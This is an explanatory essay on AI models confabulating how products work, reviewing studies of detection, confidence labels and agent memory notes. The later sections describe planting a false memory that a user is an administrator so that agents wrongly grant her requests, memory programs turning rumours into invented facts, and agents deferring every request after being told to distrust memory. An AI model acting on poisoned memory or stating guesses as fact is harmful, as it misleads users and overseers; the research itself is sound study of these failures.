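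A second method looked for these changes. It caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test set, but only 19 of 59 invented answers from a live system. A broader version, which also flagged claims that the evidence did not cover, caught 33 of the 59 invented answers but wrongly flagged 46 of 137 sound ones. Its flags would therefore often appear on correct answers, and many invented answers would have no flag.

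Evidence was also lost before it reached the model. In an experiment by Ozturk and Aydiner with 250 answerable questions, the search step selected a passage containing the answer for 221. The next step, which fits the selected text into the available space, cut out the answer in 118 of those cases. A search log would still have listed the right passage as a source, even though the model never received the relevant text. After a repair, the text survived in all 221 cases. The researchers checked only whether the text was present and did not measure how much the answers improved.

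A developer can test whether a model relies on a source by changing the source and asking again. Ozturk and Aydiner changed a value in a document, and all five answers they collected gave the new value. Five answers from an unfinished experiment are weak evidence, but the method is simple enough to use with a manual. A developer could edit a copy of Larkvault's manual to describe an unusual way of finding changes. If the model cited the manual but still described the typical way, it would not be relying on the manual for that explanation.

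A complete record doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Ozturk and Aydiner ran six checks on one record from the live system. It passed the authenticity check and failed three others, and they could not assess it on the remaining two. One of the failures was that some missing values had no stated reason, which the format was meant to prevent. Even a record that passed every check would only show what evidence the system had listed.

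### Products without documentation

All these methods depend on somebody having written down how the product works. Makers often don't publish this; Apple, for example, leaves much of its calibration documentation unpublished. User manuals mainly explain how to operate a product, and an accurate page about an older version can mislead about the current one. When nobody has published an explanation, a search will usually find explanations of similar products instead.

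In that situation, Mohammadi's added sentence would make a model reply that the material does not cover the question. That reply avoids a confabulated mechanism but, like any plain "I don't know", it also leaves out useful inferences, such as the one about encryption.

A less strict instruction could ask the model to cite the manual where it covers the question, infer from similar products where it doesn't, label each inference with a confidence level, and leave out exact details that nothing supports. Mohammadi's results do not show whether models would follow such an instruction, because the grading rules still count a hedged claim as a claim. For example, "The manual doesn't cover this, but programs of this kind normally encrypt before upload" would probably be graded as unsupported. A new version of the test could grade labeled inferences separately and compare how often models label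 their inferences with how often they present them as documented.

Part of this task should be easier than labelling claims from memory. To write "not in the manual", a model only has to detect that the information is missing from the text it was given, which the trained Llama in the television study usually did. But the manual doesn't help the model distinguish a sound inference from a guess, so the difficulties with internal signals and training still apply to that part.

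When the document is missing, users can sometimes find the answer by experiment. To find out how Larkvault detects changes, a user could alter a few characters in a file without changing its length, restore the old modification date and run a backup. A program that compares hashes of the contents would copy the file, and one that checks only size and date would skip it. The user has little reason to try this if the model's answer presents the claim about hashes as fact instead of marking it as an inference.

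## How people and other models read the labels

An accurate label is useful only if it changes what its reader believes or does. People may overlook or misread it, and a program may drop it when passing the claim on. Explanations of mechanisms are a hard case because people tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale of understanding and used it to rate how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried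 to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who can restore a file from Larkvault, the invented backup program, may feel they know how it works. Nothing they have seen it do would contradict the false claim that it compares hashes of file blocks.

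AI may strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues, without testing it, that people may mistake a shallow explanation from an easily available source for a deep one. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but predicted its decisions poorly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), many participants thought ChatGPT's explanations showed, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this. No participants in these studies rated their understanding of a device before and after reading an AI-written explanation of it, so applying the illusion to confabulated mechanisms is an inference.

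### Hedges and long explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For 122 participants, the answers came with the model's ordinary explanation.

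The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

The other 179 participants saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", in long, short and very short versions. Readers were much more confident in explanations that expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at spotting errors. Explanations of mechanisms are usually long, so they may give readers unwarranted confidence.

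Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the hedges matched the models' internal probabilities, by keeping only the ratings where they did. Readers' confidence became better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose another, they were right only 33% of the time, so a hedge can alert readers to a doubtful answer without helping them find the right one.

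The wording of a hedge can also matter. Earlier research cited in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…".

### What readers take a confidence label to mean

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that found much weaker effects. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the screenshot designs showed a right answer and half a wrong one, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Some also had a confidence label, a percentage, icons for web sources, or a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

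On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers labeled high-confidence 3.77 on average and answers labeled low-confidence 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about as much difference to the ratings. The labels shifted ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so a mistaken "low confidence" label would lead people to rate a correct answer lower. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

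The experiment measured opinions of a single screenshot, and participants had no decision to make, which may partly explain the small effects. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, while looking for more information online was among the most common.

In interviews, eight users disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. If a six-claim explanation of Larkvault is labelled "85%", a reader who thinks this means five of the claims are right will look for the wrong one, but a reader who thinks the system has checked the answer will not look for errors.

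### A warning, a mark or a list

A developer can express the same doubt as a general warning, a mark beside each claim, or a separate list of what the model inferred. Suppose a reader of the Larkvault answer has time to check two of its six claims, three of which are false. With only a general warning, the reader has to pick two at random and will find one false claim on average. With "guessed" beside the block size and the index format, the reader can check those two and find both false. A list at the end could hold the same information, but the reader would have to match its entries to the text. A warning or list is also easy to lose when someone copies part of the answer, as with the caveats that preceded invented blueprints.

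This reasoning assumes that readers use the marks to decide what to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested where to show uncertainty, with 192 participants in four equal groups. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could also follow links or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the other three saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

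| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | no significant change | 64.8% |

More detailed marks did not make people more careful. Marks on words increased agreement with the model, and the study found no evidence that the increase depended on whether the model was right. Marks on reasoning steps reduced link clicks and web searches, perhaps because people felt less need to check further after seeing a diagram of the argument. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

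The scores differed in how they were displayed and calculated, as well as where they were placed. The whole-answer score appeared as a bar, the step scores in a diagram, and the word scores as a red background. A word's probability can be low because the model had several good synonyms to choose from, even if the claim is certain. The scores were also often overconfident, so the experiment does not show what effect accurate scores would have.

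Bo, Wan and Anderson tested general disclaimers and marks on uncertain text in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). Warren and colleagues report that the marks made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues say that a simple disclaimer that stays on screen can be effective, while marks on words often slow readers down.

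### Less trust, the same reliance

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, which shows the evidence for each claim in a model's answer. It matches the answer's claims to claims in a set of research papers, then shows which of the answer's claims have no support and what the answer left out. The comparison system linked whole sentences to passages, as many commercial products do.

Twenty-six NASA researchers used both systems to edit roughly 300-word drafts that a model had written about papers on Mars exploration. Reliance is the share of the draft's wording they left unchanged, so 1 means no edits. The other measures are on seven-point scales.

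| | Sentence links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drop in trust was statistically significant, but the differences in reliance and confidence were not. With sentence links, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but this relationship almost disappeared with PaperTrail (0.06).

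More than half of the participants mentioned lack of time. They had about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more than they otherwise would. The reliance measure is also crude, since a researcher who checks a claim and finds it correct has no reason to edit it, and 26 participants may be too few to detect a modest change in behaviour. Still, a person can distrust an answer and use it anyway if checking takes too much effort.

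Detailed labels also have drawbacks. Participants called PaperTrail cluttered and rated it significantly less usable. Readers may also start to ignore labels that appear on almost every claim, but none of these experiments tested this by varying the number of labels. Warren and colleagues found that people generally judged answers marked as high-confidence more favourably than those marked as low-confidence, and some judge models also give hedged answers lower scores. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for leaving out uncertainty.

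The table shows which of the possible comparisons these studies cover.

| Comparison | Tested by |
|---|---|
| No mark, whole answer, reasoning steps or words | Villavicencio and colleagues |
| A general disclaimer and marks on uncertain text | Bo, Wan and Anderson |
| Links for sentences or evidence for each claim | Martin-Boyle and colleagues |
| Marks beside claims or a separate list of inferences | none of these studies |
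| "Recalled", "inferred" and "guessed", or no source label | none of these studies |

The last gap matters most for confabulated mechanisms. The "source labels" in Warren and colleagues' experiment were website icons, so they did not show whether the model had recalled or inferred a claim. People might react differently to "inferred from similar programs" than to "60% confident", because the first label gives them something specific to check.

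### When the reader is a model

Models increasingly read text that other models wrote, so labels have to work on models as well as people. Linguists contrast "X knows that", which commits the speaker to a claim, with "X said that", which does not. Jhang (2026) tested a similar contrast in *Hearsay or Fact?* by introducing the same information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

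The test used 240 short scenes, each with a conclusion, a sentence that makes it more likely and one that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion. Models stated the probability of the conclusion before and after reading the new sentence. Jhang tested 15 combinations of a model and a way of running it, some on only half of the scenes.

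The average change in the expected direction was between 16.1 and 28.9 percentage points. In 13 of the 15 configurations, "Someone said that" reduced the change by 2.0 to 8.9 points. In several configurations it also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often, so the models were not simply giving hearsay less weight. There is no human benchmark for how large the reduction should be.

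A shift of a few points may not change a decision. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave agents a false memory that a user called Alice had administrator rights, then had them grant or refuse her requests. Five models received the same claim in different wordings.

| Wording of the memory | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
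| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

Hedging a claim had a large effect on most of the models' decisions, but naming a user as its source had little. The models date from early 2026 or before, and the scenarios were artificial, with the memory as the only basis for a decision. If the result extends to explanations of products, "probably" would affect a model's decisions more than "inferred from similar programs" would, because the second phrase resembles an attribution. A system that passes claims to other models would then need confidence labels even if its source labels were perfect.

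A separate "unverified" tag worked less well than a hedge in the sentence itself. When a confidently worded memory had the tag, agents still wrongly granted 28–52% of requests, compared with 72% without it. A direct instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but agents with a correct memory then referred every request to a person instead of deciding.

### How a lost label turns an inference into a fact

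Agents that work over many sessions cannot keep every conversation in context, so memory programs condense conversations into short notes. Kwon tested two such programs, mem0 and LangMem, on conversations that mentioned Alice's administrator role, which she later lost. If the conversation included the change, both programs updated their notes and the agent never granted her too much access. If the change happened outside the conversation, both kept a confident statement that Alice had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted 69% or 75% of requests even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

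Notes can also leave out a source's uncertainty and add details. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) describes how mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a statement that she had been promoted around late July or early August 2026. This presented the rumour as fact and added a date that was not in the source.

How often misleading notes have lost a label depends on the text. Kwon examined 20 misleading notes from conversations written to contain hearsay, and 11 of them had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar qualification. Only two of 29 misleading notes from business emails had. The other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. One note stated that Lynn works with Steve in logistics, but the email had only asked them whether logistics could produce a report. A memory program can therefore confabulate as well as drop labels. These counts are rough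 because Kwon alone decided which notes were misleading, and in a second blind pass over 40 notes judged 28 of them the same way.

Asking another model to check the notes may not help. Two judge models caught only 30% and 50% of the 20 misleading notes from conversations. They often missed the others because they judged that the "core fact" had survived.

The format in which a doubt is written affects whether it is kept when the claim is condensed. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, with the source and certainty either in brackets after the claim or on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. Two Claude models then condensed each claim, along with seven other notes, into a total of 25 or 12 words. A model that saw only the condensed text judged whether it still presented the claim as doubtful.

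| | Doubt in brackets | Doubt in a labelled field |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% survived | 30.3% survived |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% survived | 56.1% survived |

A repeat on Haiku, with 60 new claims and a prediction published in advance, found nearly the same difference. Adding words to the bracketed version did not help. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences did about as well as the labelled fields, though the test could have missed a difference. The fields worked badly when sources disagreed, because each had room for only one entry. Kwon compares the fields to languages such as Tariana, in which speakers must state the source of a claim. The comparison is imperfect, since even the better format lost many of the doubts under these very tight word limits.

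Suppose an agent writes, "Programs of this kind often compare hashes, so Larkvault probably does." A memory program shortens this to "Larkvault compares hashes of file blocks." The next week, another agent relies on the note and wrongly assumes that Larkvault will back up files whose contents have changed but whose size and date have not.

The second agent read the claim in its notes rather than inventing it, so it could accurately label it "read in a document", which gives the claim more authority than the original "probably" did. The error is also hard to undo, because the note no longer shows that the claim was an inference, and the conversation that showed this may be gone. Repeated rewriting makes losing the doubt more likely. If a doubt had a 56% chance of surviving each rewrite independently, only 31% of doubts would survive two rewrites and 18% would survive three.

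Keeping the hedge in the stored sentence reduces this risk, and a second source can catch remaining errors. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable directory of access rights alongside the false memory, they granted no unauthorized requests and still approved legitimate ones. The equivalent for Larkvault would be checking the manual or running a test backup before relying on the note.
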